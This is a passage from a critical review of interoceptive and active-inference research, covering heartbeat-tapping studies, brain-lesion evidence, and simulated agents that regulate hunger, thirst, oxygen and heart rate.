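Breath-holding raised precision in the healthy group but in none of the patient groups. A model that treated all patients alike, but allowed them to differ from healthy people, was about 140 times better supported than one with no differences. Evidence for a difference in priors was lacking. If the model is right, the patients' brains failed to give more weight to a signal that had become clearer, but their expectations were not unusually strong.

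The effect is small in practical terms. The published averages for the healthy and patient groups differ by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. If we put those averages into the equation, a healthy person who taps in response to beats would tap in 23% of the half-intervals after a beat and 14% of those before one, while a typical patient would tap in about 20% and 16%.

Lavalley, Hakimi and colleagues (2024), in *Transdiagnostic failure to adapt interoceptive precision estimates*, repeated the study with 285 new participants and a preregistered analysis plan. Precision during the breath-hold was again higher in healthy people, at 0.058 against 0.040 in patients. However, the interaction between group and condition was statistically significant only after they adjusted for variables such as age, heart rate and medication. They had also excluded 172 people because video showed them taking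 their own pulse. A classifier trained on the first sample did little better than chance at identifying patients in the second. The difference between groups seems real, but we can infer little from it about any individual.

The model's fit to people's tapping doesn't show that brains do Bayesian inference. The model has two adjustable parameters for each person, *p* and *r*, and only two tapping rates to match, one after heartbeats and one before. Any two rates strictly between 0 and 100% correspond to exactly one pair of parameter values, so the model always matches them. Signal detection theory, a much older method, describes the same two rates with measures of sensitivity and bias, without assuming that the brain makes predictions. The model's accuracy on individual choices adds little support. It matched 85% of people's choices in the no-guessing condition, but people tapped so rarely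 that always choosing "no tap" would have matched roughly 80%.

The study found that when everyone held their breath, patients' taps followed their heartbeats less closely than healthy people's did. That could be because patients' brains gave signals from the heart too little weight, as Smith and colleagues propose, or because the signals reaching their brains were weaker. The study adjusted for heart rate and for the time the pulse takes to travel, which makes a purely bodily explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. It is also unclear which causes which, because being anxious or depressed might make people worse at attending to their hearts.

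Another result fits poorly with the idea that the brain constantly revises its predictions. Smith and colleagues compared their model with a version in which people update their expectations over the course of the minute. The version with learning did better for the tones, but the version without it did better for heartbeats under the no-guessing instruction, with or without the breath-hold. They suggest that the heartbeat was too faint to learn from.

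### Damage to the insula, the cortex and the brainstem

Unlike experiments on healthy brains, studies of brain damage can show which parts of the brain are necessary for feeling. Barrett and Simmons's model gives a central role to the insula, where the brain compares its predictions about the body with the body's signals. If this comparison produces bodily feeling, destroying the insula should abolish that feeling.

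In 2013 Antonio Damasio, Hanna Damasio and Daniel Tranel described a patient who still had bodily feelings and emotions after a herpes infection of the brain had destroyed his insula on both sides. Other brain areas may have taken over, so we can't tell from one patient how feeling works in everyone, but the case is hard to reconcile with the view that the insula is the only source of feeling.

Solms argues that feeling doesn't need the cortex. In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* (Solms, 2019), he relies partly on children with hydranencephaly, who are born with most of the cortex missing. The neurologist Alan Shewmon and colleagues assessed four such children and judged all of them conscious. Solms also quotes the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker, who spent a week with five families and recorded four hours of video. The children, aged between 10 months and 5 years,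 smiled and laughed, arched their backs and cried when upset, and preferred particular toys, tunes and people. Some learned to work switches that turned on a favourite toy. Several animal species also remain awake and act with apparent purpose after surgeons remove the cortex.

Solms reports that the smallest brainstem lesions known to cause coma lie in or near the parabrachial nuclei, clusters of cells in the upper brainstem that receive signals from the internal organs. In Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), Damasio says that damage to the cortex can impair consciousness but brainstem damage ends it. He adds that every patient with a complete loss of consciousness whom his group investigated had brainstem damage. Damasio concludes that consciousness begins with feelings about the state of the body, which the brainstem and the interoceptive system make possible, while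 the cortex supplies images of the outside world.

Those who think consciousness arises in the cortex commonly reply that the brainstem nuclei are "enablers" of consciousness and don't provide its content, a view Solms quotes from the neuroscientist Christof Koch. Cardiac arrest also causes unconsciousness, but that doesn't show that consciousness arises in the heart. Solms answers that if the brainstem only switched the cortex on, children without a cortex would be awake but blank, whereas they show pleasure and distress.

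That answer is good if the children's behaviour expresses feelings, but the two sides dispute whether it does. The children can't report what they feel, and laughing and crying might occur without feeling. Their brains also developed without a cortex, so their brainstems may do work that a typical brainstem doesn't. Adult cases are evidence against the answer. After oxygen deprivation, some people with widespread damage to the cortex and thalamus but a working brainstem open their eyes and go through cycles of sleep and waking, yet show no sign of awareness. Damasio's contrast between cortex and brainstem is too simple to account for these patients.

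The evidence against the insula as the sole seat of feeling is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence that a brainstem can feel on its own is suggestive at best. If Solms and Damasio are right that it can, the theory of interoceptive inference needs revising. Seth and Friston tentatively suggest that the conscious predictions are the ones high in the hierarchy, and a child without a cortex presumably has few of those, so feeling would have to depend on something simpler. Lesion studies can't show whether this involves prediction, because destroying the parabrachial nuclei removes the signals from the body along with any predictions about them.

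### Separating active inference from its rivals

The same gap appears in research on active inference generally. *Prediction in action*, a review of the theory's empirical support, collects predictions that distinguish active inference from rivals such as reinforcement learning and optimal control theory. For example, people choosing between options of equal value should prefer the one that teaches them more, and they should dampen incoming sensations before they can begin a movement. The review finds existing work consistent with some of these predictions, but calls the support "fragmentary" because few studies were designed to test the theories against each other. The review covers planning, decision-making, movement and adaptation to changed sensations, but not the regulation of the internal organs.

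Samara (2026), in *Predict this*, finds the same weakness in interoception research and uses anxiety as an example. On one predictive explanation, anxious people hold overly precise beliefs about threatening bodily states. On another, their brains give bodily signals too little precision. A study that only shows that anxious people perform differently on a heartbeat task could be taken to support either. To separate them, researchers would have to change people's expectations in one condition and signal quality in another, and see which has the larger effect on anxious people. They would also need to rule out non-predictive explanations, such as anxious people's tendency to attend to threats.

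Smith and colleagues' task comes close to this design, and its results favour signal quality. But it compares only two versions of the predictive account, so a non-predictive account might explain the results equally well.

The task also provides a rough test of whether predictions cause feelings. Telling people not to guess cut the healthy group's prior from 0.44 to 0.15, but the group's average rating of how intensely they felt their heartbeat fell only from 21 to 18 out of 100. Holding their breath, which changed the signal, raised the rating to 38. If the model's prior is a prediction about the heart, a large change in prediction had little effect on the feeling. Another reading, more favorable to the idea that predictions cause feelings, is that the instruction only changed how sure people had to be before tapping, in which case the experiment never altered their predictions.

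Writers on interoceptive inference claim that predictions about the body correlate with feelings, cause them, or constitute them. The data best support correlation, mainly between feelings and the processing of bodily signals. There is also some evidence of causation, since flashes timed to the heartbeat alter the sense of owning a body, but those experiments changed the timing of a signal and not a prediction about it. To show that predictions cause bodily feelings, an experiment would have to change what people expect of their bodies while the bodily signals stay the same, and find that their feelings change. None of this evidence bears on whether predictions constitute feelings.

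## How a simulated agent regulates one bodily need

Experiments on people have not settled whether brains regulate the body by active inference. Simulations can test the narrower question of whether an agent that used active inference would keep its body regulated. The simplest case, an agent with one need and two possible actions, is small enough to work out by hand.

### Eating or waiting

Such an agent repeats a loop. A sensor gives a noisy reading of the body, and the agent combines it with what it had predicted to form a belief about its condition. It uses that belief to predict the outcome of each action, scores the predictions and picks an action. The action changes the body, and the sensor gives a new reading.

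Choosing an action is the step that needs arithmetic. The numbers here are made up for illustration. The agent's sensor can read "fed" or "hungry", and the agent's preferences give "fed" a probability of 0.95 and "hungry" a probability of 0.05. If the agent waits, it predicts that the next reading will be "fed" with probability 0.6 and "hungry" with probability 0.4. If it eats, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, since a meal sometimes fails to help.

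Suppose at first that the sensor never makes a mistake. Neither action then carries any ambiguity, so the expected free energy of each is just its risk, the divergence between the readings the agent predicts and the ones it prefers:

$$\text{risk of waiting} = 0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.95} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.05} \approx 0.556$$

$$\text{risk of eating} = 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.95} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.05} \approx 0.021$$

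The unit is the nat, a measure of information based on natural logarithms. Waiting scores badly because of its second term, as the agent predicts "hungry" with probability 0.4 but its preferences give "hungry" a probability of only 0.05.

To turn scores into a choice, Grimbly and colleagues make the probability of each plan proportional to *e*<sup>−γ*G*</sup>, where *G* is the plan's expected free energy. The number γ is the policy precision, which sets how strictly the agent follows its scores. With a policy precision of 4,

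$$P(\text{eat}) = \frac{e^{-4 \times 0.021}}{e^{-4 \times 0.021} + e^{-4 \times 0.556}} \approx 0.89$$

The agent therefore eats about 90% of the time. A policy precision of 1 would lower this to 63%, and a policy precision of 10 would raise it above 99%.

### Changing the preference or the sensor

The next table changes one part of the example at a time and keeps the policy precision at 4. In the rows with a faulty sensor, the sensor sometimes reports the wrong state, but the agent's true chance of being fed is still 60% after waiting and 90% after eating.

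| Version of the example | Risk of waiting | Risk of eating | Probability of eating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (prefers "fed" at 0.95, perfect sensor) | 0.556 | 0.021 | 0.89 |
| Prefers "fed" at 0.99 | 1.175 | 0.144 | 0.98 |
| Prefers "fed" at 0.80 | 0.105 | 0.037 | 0.57 |
| Prefers "fed" at 0.70 | 0.023 | 0.116 | 0.41 |
| Sensor right 80% of the time | 0.661 | 0.244 | 0.84 |
| Sensor right 65% of the time | 0.744 | 0.506 | 0.72 |
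| Sensor right 50% of the time | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.50 |

In the row for 0.70, the agent prefers being fed but waits more often than it eats, because risk measures the mismatch between two distributions. An agent that wants to read "fed" 70% of the time is closer to its target at 60% than at 90%. It starts to eat more often than it waits at a preference of about 0.76. A reward-maximising agent that valued being fed even slightly more than not being fed would always lean towards eating.

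The same result follows from the other form of the score, which adds how much the agent likes the readings it expects to how much it expects to learn from them. The outcome of waiting is less certain, so the agent expects to learn more from waiting (0.673 nats) than from eating (0.325 nats). When its preference for being fed is weak, this extra information outweighs the benefit of eating, and the agent favors waiting. A designer who wants the agent to survive must therefore make it prefer the right readings strongly enough.

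Sensor noise raises the ambiguity of both actions equally, so the ambiguity term cancels out. But noise also makes the readings the agent expects after eating more similar to those it expects after waiting. At 65% accuracy, the level of the gridworld agent's sensors, the probability of eating falls to 0.72. At 50%, the sensor is no better than chance and the agent has no reason to prefer either action.

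Sensor noise that affects one action more than the other can reverse the agent's choice. Suppose the sensor is perfect while the agent waits but right only 80% of the time while it digests a meal. Eating then adds 0.50 nats of ambiguity to a risk of 0.244, for a total of 0.744, while waiting still scores 0.556. The agent eats only 32% of the time because its sensor is less reliable during digestion.

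Sensor noise also changes what the agent believes after it acts. Suppose the agent eats and is 90% confident that it is now fed, but its sensor then reads "hungry". If the sensor is right 90% of the time, Bayes's rule gives a 50% chance that the agent is hungry. If the sensor is right 65% of the time, the chance is only 17%, and the agent will mostly act as if it were fed.

Different settings can also produce the same behaviour. An agent that prefers "fed" at 0.875 and has a perfect sensor eats 72% of the time, and so does an agent that prefers "fed" at 0.95 and has a sensor that is right 65% of the time. Someone who only counted meals could not tell the weak preference from the poor sensor. Grimbly and colleagues point out more generally that a model can reproduce an animal's behaviour without showing which mechanism the animal uses.

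A successful simulation shows that a mechanism is sufficient for some behaviour, but other mechanisms may be sufficient too, including ones outside active inference. Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues, including Seth and Friston, accept this in *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (2024). They write that the framework's novelty lies in its generality, not in unique predictions, and that many narrower models are consistent with it or equivalent to it.

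### Homeostatic, allostatic and goal-directed control

The agent in the example compares the expected results of its actions before choosing. Much of the body's regulation involves no such comparison, and some of it requires looking much further ahead. In 2022 Alexander Tschantz, Giovanni Pezzulo, Anil Seth and colleagues simulated homeostatic, allostatic and goal-directed control of the body, and argued that each corresponds to a different generative model. In *Computational Models of Interoception and Body Regulation* (2021), Petzschner, Garfinkel and colleagues described a similar progression in the field, from fixed reflexes to control that takes context, experience and expectations into account.

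Homeostatic control needs the smallest model. This model contains an expected value for a bodily variable, which serves as the set point, and a rule for how that variable produces signals. Together these predict the signals, and reflexes act to fulfil the prediction. Seth and Friston take this idea from the active inference account of movement. In that account, the brain sends down a prediction of the signals from a muscle's stretch receptors, rather than a command to contract, and a reflex moves the limb until the signals match the prediction.

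*The free energy principle for action and perception* (Buckley, Kim and colleagues, 2017) includes code for a very simple agent called a Bayesian thermostat. The agent can move along a line away from a heat source. It starts where the temperature is 20 and prefers 4. For the first quarter of the run it cannot move, so it can only revise its estimate of the temperature, which settles between what it senses and what it expects. Once it can move, it also uses prediction error to adjust its speed, without comparing plans, and heads for the spot about 4.9 units from the source where the temperature is 4.

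Whyte and colleagues report that in the homeostatic simulation by Tschantz and colleagues, altering the precision of the bodily signals made the adjustment fail. This makes sense because the size of a reflex's correction is the prediction error multiplied by its precision. If a variable falls 1.5 units below its set point, a signal with a precision of 1 produces a correction of 1.5. With a precision of 0.2, the correction is only 0.3, so the agent hardly responds even though its body is just as far out of range. Smith and colleagues inferred a similar fault in the patients in their heartbeat-tapping study. Too much precision also causes trouble, because the reflex then reacts to random fluctuations in the signal.

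Allostatic control requires a model that extends over time, so that the agent can predict a disturbance and shift the expected value before the disturbance arrives. *Allostatic Self-efficacy*, a 2016 paper on fatigue and depression, simulates this with a fictitious bodily variable. The variable has a set point of 1, and disturbances of size 1.5 push it away from that value. After the first disturbance, the reflex brings the variable back to 1. The set point then rises to 2, representing a prediction of more disturbances. No new disturbance has arrived yet, but the gap between the new set point and the current value is a prediction error, so the reflex starts pushing the variable up. If the next disturbance lowers the variable by 1.5, it will fall from 2 to 0.5, instead of from 1 to −0.5.

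The simulation leaves out the part of the model that predicts disturbances, so it shows how a prediction could prepare the body but not how an agent would learn when to make one. Errors in that part would cause dysfunction even if the agent's sensors and reflexes worked perfectly. For example, an agent that kept predicting disturbances that never came would hold its variable at 2 indefinitely.

Goal-directed control also requires a model of what the agent's actions do. According to Whyte and colleagues, Tschantz and colleagues combined two kinds of model for this. One is a partially observable Markov decision process, the kind of planning model the gridworld agent uses, in which actions change hidden states that the agent can observe only indirectly. The other is a predictive coding network, in which each level predicts the activity of the level below and receives the prediction errors in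 return. The first kind is used to choose among a few distinct options, while the second suits signals that vary continuously, as most bodily signals do.

The choice between eating and waiting is a simple example of goal-directed control, which can fail if the agent is wrong about what its actions do. If its model predicted the same effect for eating and waiting, both actions would get the same score and the agent would eat half the time, however good its sensor and however strong its preference for being fed.

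Pezzulo and colleagues suggest that evolution may have built the more complex controllers on top of the simpler ones. In their scheme, precision helps determine whether an animal acts from habit or from planning. This would explain why people eat at noon even when they know they aren't hungry.

Tschantz and colleagues say their models can make detailed predictions about the physiological and brain signals that go with healthy and faulty control. These predictions could help distinguish the two agents that eat equally often, because a weak preference and a poor sensor could produce different signals in the heart or brain even though they may lead to the same meals.

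### An agent that sees between heartbeats

In all these examples the body is only something to regulate. *In the Body's Eye* (Allen, Levy and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated agent whose body also affects what it can see. At each step the agent sees a picture of either flowers or a spider, and gets a signal about whether its heart is filling (diastole) or contracting (systole). The picture is clear during diastole, but during systole the agent's vision gives it no information. This exaggerates the hypothesis that pressure sensors in the arteries inhibit processing in the brain each time the heart contracts.

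When the agent is relaxed, its heart spends two steps filling (diastole) for every step contracting (systole). When it is aroused, its heart alternates between one step of each, so it beats faster. The agent prefers to be in systole when it sees a spider and in diastole when it sees flowers. A fast heartbeat is therefore its preferred response to a spider, but it also leaves the agent less time to check whether there is one.

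Allen and colleagues ran the simulation 60 times. In each run, the agent saw flowers for 14 trials while its heart kept a resting rhythm. A spider appeared on the fifteenth trial, and 85 more trials followed. When the heart signal was working, the agent's heart rate jumped after the spider and then gradually slowed. The probability it assigned to the next picture being a spider rose from about 25% to almost 65%.

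This resembles the startle reflex in people, but the designers gave the agent a preference for a contracting heart in the presence of spiders, so it's not surprising that spiders sped up its heart. The simulation shows that the parts built into the model, including the slow return to normal, work together.

The agent's expectation of a spider rose by about five percentage points each time its heart contracted. The model assumes that a picture has a 90% chance of staying the same from one step to the next. If the agent is 95% sure that it is looking at flowers and then cannot see for a step, it becomes only 86% sure. Allen and colleagues suggest that this could help explain experiments in which fearful pictures had a stronger effect when they appeared in time with the heartbeat.

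In half of the runs, the agent got no useful signal from its heart, as if someone had cut the nerve. These agents had a weaker heart response to the spider and changed their expectations less. An agent that doesn't know which phase its heart is in can't tell whether to trust what it sees, so it gives less weight to seeing a spider. Before the spider appeared, these agents rated the probability of a spider about 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the other agents did. Allen and colleagues compare this to hallucination and suggest a link to psychosis. That seems overstated, since the agents still thought flowers were more likely.

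The agents with a useless signal also had accurate models, because they modeled the signal as useless. A brain that trusted a broken signal, or ignored a good one, would have an inaccurate model. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch between the model and the body might be more relevant to disorders in which the brain fails to regulate the body as it expects to.

The last simulations tested whether different faults leave recognisable patterns in the heartbeat. An agent with ordinary settings had a heart rate of 63.5 beats per minute, compared with 84 for one with a strong prior expectation of being aroused and 59.5 for one with perfectly reliable heart signals. The hope is that doctors could eventually work backwards from a patient's heart recordings to the fault.

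These heart rates mainly show how much of the time each agent was aroused. Allen and colleagues set each step to 350 milliseconds so that the ordinary agent's heart would beat about 60 times a minute. At that setting, a relaxed cycle of three steps gives 57 beats per minute, and an aroused cycle of two steps gives 86. The agent with perfect heart signals also had a stronger prior expectation of being relaxed than the ordinary agent, 65% against 55%. That expectation, rather than its signals, might explain its slower heart.

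Allen and colleagues call the model a proof of principle. They also say that including interoception justifies talking about "affect". The model contains a simulated heart that speeds up and a probability that a spider is present, but not the higher-level inferences to which they attribute the experience of fear.

### An agent with a stress hormone

The spider-watching agent can't die, however badly it regulates its heart. Khan and Lowe (2024), in *Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework*, gave their agent an energy reserve that runs from 0 to 1 and drops by 0.03 at each step, and the agent dies if it reaches 0. Whenever energy is below a target, initially 0.7, the agent receives a signal called "tummy rumble". Food has a 20% chance of appearing at each step, and a meal restores 0.4. The agent also has a reserve for company, which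 drops at the same rate, but running out of it isn't fatal. At each step the agent can eat, play with a friend or explore, and exploring guarantees that both food and a friend will be there on the next step.

Khan and Lowe wanted prediction error to change the agent's body as well as its beliefs and actions, so they added a simulated version of the stress hormone cortisol. Cortisol rises when the agent's observations become more surprising than a step earlier, and when its best and worst actions look about equally good. Cortisol then adjusts the energy target. In one version of the agent, high cortisol also slows learning.

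Khan and Lowe ran four versions ten times each, for up to 300 steps:

| Version | Learns how its condition changes | Cortisol adjusts the energy target | Share of run survived (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | 41 ± 7% |
| B | Yes | No | 68 ± 7% |
| C | No | Yes | 89 ± 4% |
| D | Yes, at a rate that depends on cortisol | Yes | 96 ± 4% |

Version A chose to play 87% of the time and to eat the other 13%. It never explored, even when it was almost certain that it was neither hungry nor lonely. Khan and Lowe describe its strategy as eating only when absolutely necessary, which is risky when food appears at random. Version C never explored either but survived more than twice as long.

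The agent's average energy target rose from 0.7 to 0.81. A reserve at the higher target lasts 27 steps without food, compared with 23 at the lower one, and the agent's stomach rumbles earlier. That change seems small for such a large gain, and the timing may matter more than the average. In version D, the target rose early in the run, when the agent's predictions were poor, and fell as the agent learned.

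The experiment has no version with a higher target that stays fixed, so it's impossible to tell how much of the benefit came from adjusting the target and how much came from having a higher one. The gap between A and C is too large to be due to chance over ten runs, but the gap between C and D could be. Version D also regulated its need for company poorly.

The agent looks ahead only in a limited sense. It responds to a run of surprises by keeping more energy in reserve, without forecasting a food shortage, as a person might stock the cupboard after several unexplained power cuts. This takes little computation and may be how some real stress responses work, although Khan and Lowe don't claim that their version is biologically accurate. The simulated cortisol also does no damage, whereas in animals long periods of high cortisol are harmful. Because version D had the highest cortisol levels,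 Khan and Lowe argue that version C better balances survival and stress.

Khan and Lowe say that names such as "tummy rumble" and "loneliness" are illustrative, because the agent is a disembodied program. But they also plot how quickly the agent's surprise is changing and call this its internal "affective valence", following earlier work that links feeling good or bad to changes in prediction error. Relabeling the plot would not change how long the agent survives, so its survival is no evidence that it feels anything.

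## How an agent chooses between competing needs

Khan and Lowe's agent needed food and company, but only hunger could kill it. Animals have several needs that are fatal to ignore, and they have to decide which to meet first.

### Why several needs are harder than one

A surplus of one resource an agent needs can't make up for a shortage of another. A full stomach doesn't help someone hold their breath, and an agent dies when any one of its reserves runs out.

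In the October 2026 version of AffectWorld, a gridworld by Grimbly and colleagues, drinking conflicts with breathing. A drink restores a third of the thirst scale, or about 3.3 points, so the agent has to spend about three steps in ten on the water square to keep up with its thirst. It loses oxygen there twice as fast as it recovers on land, so it will eventually drown if it spends more than one step in three there. It must also reach the food square before its food runs out.

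The agent also has to know which reserve is lowest. If its sensing capacity is limited, reading one signal more accurately means reading the others less accurately. Planning also involves trade-offs between needs, because the planner scores each need separately and adds up the scores. A plan that is excellent for food and bad for oxygen can beat a balanced plan unless the agent's preference against low oxygen is steep enough.

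### Aiming a limited budget of precision

In an August 2026 experiment, Grimbly and colleagues gave an agent four body signals: hunger, thirst, suffocation and an inert signal that never changes. Each signal has a precision, the chance that the agent reads it correctly, and the four precisions can add up to at most 2.60. An agent that divides the full 2.60 evenly reads each signal correctly 65% of the time.

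The other agent directs its budget to its most urgent need, which it picks at each step using its beliefs about its body. The signal for that need is then right 90% of the time, while the signals for the other three drop to about 56.7%. The agents were otherwise the same. Each ran for 100 episodes of up to 60 steps on one map, learning what its readings meant as it went. Grimbly and colleagues repeated this 32 times on each of 11 maps.

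The aimed agent survived to the end in 41.4% of its episodes, compared with 19.9% for the even agent. A planner that knew the true rules of the world survived in about 66%, so aiming the budget closed a little under half of the gap between the even agent and this ceiling.

The doubling depends on which maps go into the average. On the hardest maps, every agent scored zero because one resource was six steps from the start and a full reserve in this version lasts only five. The even agent also scored zero on the medium maps. On the five easy maps in the average, the aimed agent survived 69.6% of its episodes, 29 percentage points more than the even agent.

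After seeing the results, Grimbly and colleagues also left out a twelfth map, on which the even agent collapsed. They call this conservative because including the map would widen the gap. But with all twelve maps the rates are 0.378 and 0.174, so the gap is slightly smaller, though the ratio is slightly larger.

A third agent used the same values, 0.90 and 0.567, but sharpened the signal for its least urgent need. It survived less often than the even agent, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.108 to 0.181 for its survival rate. Grimbly and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from tracking need and not merely from uneven attention.

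This control is weaker than it looks, because the reversed agent may have done badly from sensing its body less well overall. The inert signal always counts as having zero need, so the reversed agent would usually have given its extra precision to that signal or to a reserve that was already full. When the inert signal gets the 0.90, the three real needs share a total precision of 1.70, compared with 1.95 in the even agent.

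In another control, the extra precision stayed permanently on hunger. On the easy maps, this agent and the one that switched between needs both survived about 83% of episodes once their performance had settled. Switching raised survival by 23.5 percentage points when hunger and thirst alternated as the more urgent need. This fits the idea that prioritising helps an agent only when the relative urgency of its needs changes.

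The advantage also shrank in a less predictable world. When each visit to a food square had a 2% chance of turning the food to poison, the aimed agent led by 34 percentage points. At a 10% chance it led by 4 points, and both agents nearly always died.

### Perceiving better or planning better

A more precise signal could help the agent by improving its estimate of its body or by changing how it scores its plans. Grimbly and colleagues separated these effects by removing the sharpened signal model from one process at a time.

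When the planner was made to assume that all signals were equally precise, survival on easy maps fell by 20 percentage points, about half of the benefit. An agent that used the sharpened model in its planner but not in perception survived 86.5% of its episodes on the same maps, compared with 69.6% for the full agent. The sample was smaller, so the difference could be chance, but there is no sign that better perception was helping.

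Sensory precision can affect which plan an agent chooses. The agent that chose between eating and waiting ate 72% of the time with a sensor that was right 65% of the time. With nothing else changed, it would eat 88% of the time if its sensor were right 90% of the time, and 61% if its sensor were right 56.7% of the time. Making a sensor more accurate therefore has partly the same effect as strengthening a preference.

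Some other results are hard to explain by where the agent directed its attention. Grimbly and colleagues varied how firmly the agent held its starting assumptions about what its readings meant. When it held them very firmly, the aimed agent survived about 90.5% of its later episodes, the reversed agent survived 49.2%, and the even agent survived none. Directing precision to the wrong need was therefore much better than spreading it evenly.

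A test of different budgets has a similar problem. With a budget of 4.0, the even agent can read all four signals perfectly, while the aimed agent's rule caps the accuracy of its chosen signal at 0.90, making that signal the least accurate of the four. The aimed agent still won by at least 32 points at every budget. According to the supplement, the even agent in this test ran on a different implementation, so the result can't show that aiming helps at every budget.

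According to the main text, the agent learned what its hunger readings meant about 2.4 times faster when it aimed its precision. But according to the supplement, the aimed agent's hunger model was better from the first episode, and its learning speed didn't clearly differ from that of the agent it was compared with. After the same number of observations, the aimed agent's model scored 0.629 for accuracy, the reversed agent's 0.524 and the even agent's 0.299. The reversed agent had the least precise hunger signal but a more accurate model than the even agent, so something other than the signal's precision must have contributed.

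### Sharpening a signal or strengthening a preference

The August experiment couldn't rule out that an agent would do just as well if it simply preferred relief more strongly when a need became urgent. Grimbly and colleagues tested this in October 2026 by building both responses into one agent and switching them on separately and together.

The precision response works as before, but divides a budget of 1.95 among three signals. The signal for the most urgent need gets 0.90 and the other two get 0.525 each. The preference response changes the value of the squares and leaves the sensors unchanged. Food is worth 15 minus the agent's estimate of its food reserve, so its value rises from 5 when the agent is full to 15 when it is starving. Water works the same way. If the agent believes one of these reserves is below one point, the square for the other need gets a value of −500, which should keep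 the agent away from it.

| Agent | Share of 120 steps survived | Steps survived, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Even precision, fixed preferences | 0.56 | 67 |
| Stronger preference for relief | 0.67 | 80 |
| Sharper signal for the most urgent need | 0.83 | 100 |
| Both | 0.94 | 113 |

On these 11 maps, the gains from precision and from the combination are clear, but the gain from preferences alone has a 95% interval that runs from a loss of 0.06 to a gain of 0.27. The comparison also favours precision, because the precision response can target oxygen and the preference response can't. Oxygen recovers on any land square, so no particular square relieves a lack of it the way food relieves hunger.

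It would be a mistake to compare these figures with the August ones, because the two experiments measure survival differently:

| | August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Resources on the map | Two food squares, two water squares | One of each |
| Needs that can kill | Hunger and thirst | Hunger, thirst and lack of oxygen |
| Signals sharing the budget | Four, one of them inert | Three |
| Length of an episode | 60 steps | 120 steps |
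| Meaning of "survival" | Share of episodes in which the agent lived to the end | Average share of the episode that the agent lived |
| Planner values information about the body | No | Yes |

An agent that always died on the second-to-last step would score 0 by the August measure and 0.99 by the October one.

In the October experiment, precision improved the agent's perception very little. It lowered the agent's uncertainty about its needs by about 0.0014 nats, while the uncertainty of a coin toss is 0.69 nats. The agent already knew its body's dynamics, so it could mostly keep track of its reserves by counting steps. Survival didn't change on any map when the preference response used the true reserve levels instead of the agent's estimates.

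Another variant left the sensors unchanged and sharpened only the agent's model of them, yet still improved survival by 0.33 on six of the maps. This supports the idea that precision helps these agents mainly by changing which need drives the plan. Solms and his colleagues argue that agents feel this kind of prioritising, but these experiments measure only survival, perception and learning.

### A prediction that failed

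On the original maps, stronger preferences seemed to help on the five maps where the baseline agent struggled, with a gain of 0.36, and to hurt on the six where it coped, with a loss of 0.11. Grimbly and colleagues noticed this pattern after seeing the results, so they tested it on 72 new maps with an analysis they had fixed in advance. They sorted the new maps into three groups of 24 by how long the baseline agent survived in separate runs.

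Stronger preferences improved survival by 0.190 on the easiest maps and 0.059 on the middle group. On the difficult maps, they changed survival by −0.008, with an interval from −0.025 to 0.016. This is the reverse of the predicted pattern.

The test may have had little chance of success. On 51 of the 72 maps, the baseline agent survived ten of the episode's 120 steps. A full reserve of food or water lasts ten steps, so the agent was probably dying before it reached one of the resources. Stronger preferences can't help much if the food is beyond the three steps the agent can plan ahead. The 51 tied maps also had to be ranked by other features, such as travel distance, so the difficult group doesn't reflect only how badly the baseline agent did.

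Over all 72 maps, stronger preferences improved survival by 0.080 on average, and sharper signals improved it by between 0.076 and 0.147. Making both changes improved survival by more than the sum of the separate gains. But on the original maps, the combined gain of 0.38 was exactly the sum of the separate average gains, 0.11 and 0.27.

Strong preferences also narrowed what the agent learned about its body. In a separate, longer run, an agent with strengthened preferences visited 7 to 12 percentage points fewer of the possible need levels. Its learned model of what its readings meant was worse when averaged over all levels, but slightly better on the levels it visited. The preferences affect learning only through the agent's behavior, since they are not part of the learning rule. An agent that eats early rarely comes close to starving, so it learns little about the readings that state produces.

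This could matter in an emergency, because an agent that has always kept itself well fed might misread its body the first time food runs short. But on the original maps, strong preferences kept the agent's most endangered need about 5 percentage points further from the fatal limit, so the agent would have fewer emergencies.

### Rewarding relief instead

The main rival method is homeostatic reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for moving its body closer to its set points. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define a "drive" that measures how far the body is from where it should be, and a reward equal to the reduction in drive:

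$$D(H_t) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_i \left|h_i^* - h_{i,t}\right|^n} \qquad\qquad r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

*H<sub>t</sub>* is the state of the whole body at time *t*, *h<sub>i,t</sub>* is the level of need *i*, and *h<sub>i</sub>*\* is its set point. The modeller chooses the numbers *m* and *n*.

If *n* is greater than *m* and *m* is greater than 1, an urgent need reduces the reward for satisfying any other. Suppose *n* is 4, *m* is 2, and an agent is four points short of food and one point short of water. Restoring one point of food earns a reward of about 7, while restoring one point of water earns 0.03. The water would earn 1 if the agent weren't hungry. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to experiments in which hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduces an animal's appetite for phosphorus.

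The agent must also discount later rewards, counting them for less than immediate ones. Without discounting, the rewards along any path add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. A path on which the agent nearly starves would then be worth as much as one on which it stays comfortable, provided both finish in the same place. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with discounting, maximizing reward is the same as minimizing the discounted sum of deviations.

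The method can also produce allostasis. Alcohol lowers body temperature, and animals that repeatedly receive a cue before an alcohol injection learn to warm themselves in advance. A simulated agent learned to do the same, because warming up early led to a smaller temperature deviation later.

In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to a simulated four-legged body with eight motorised joints. The agent had to learn to walk to red and blue food balls and keep two nutrients in balance. Its reward was the reduction in the squared distance between its nutrient levels and their set points, minus small penalties for bad posture and effort.

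After training, Yoshida and colleagues gave the simulated animals only foods with a fixed mixture of the two nutrients, so the animals had to eat too much of one, too little of the other, or settle somewhere in between. They reproduced three kinds of compromise that biologists have observed in locusts, depending on how the simulated body processed nutrients. When the researchers gave one nutrient more weight than the other, up to 16 times as much, the animals shifted from balancing both towards regulating only the favoured one.

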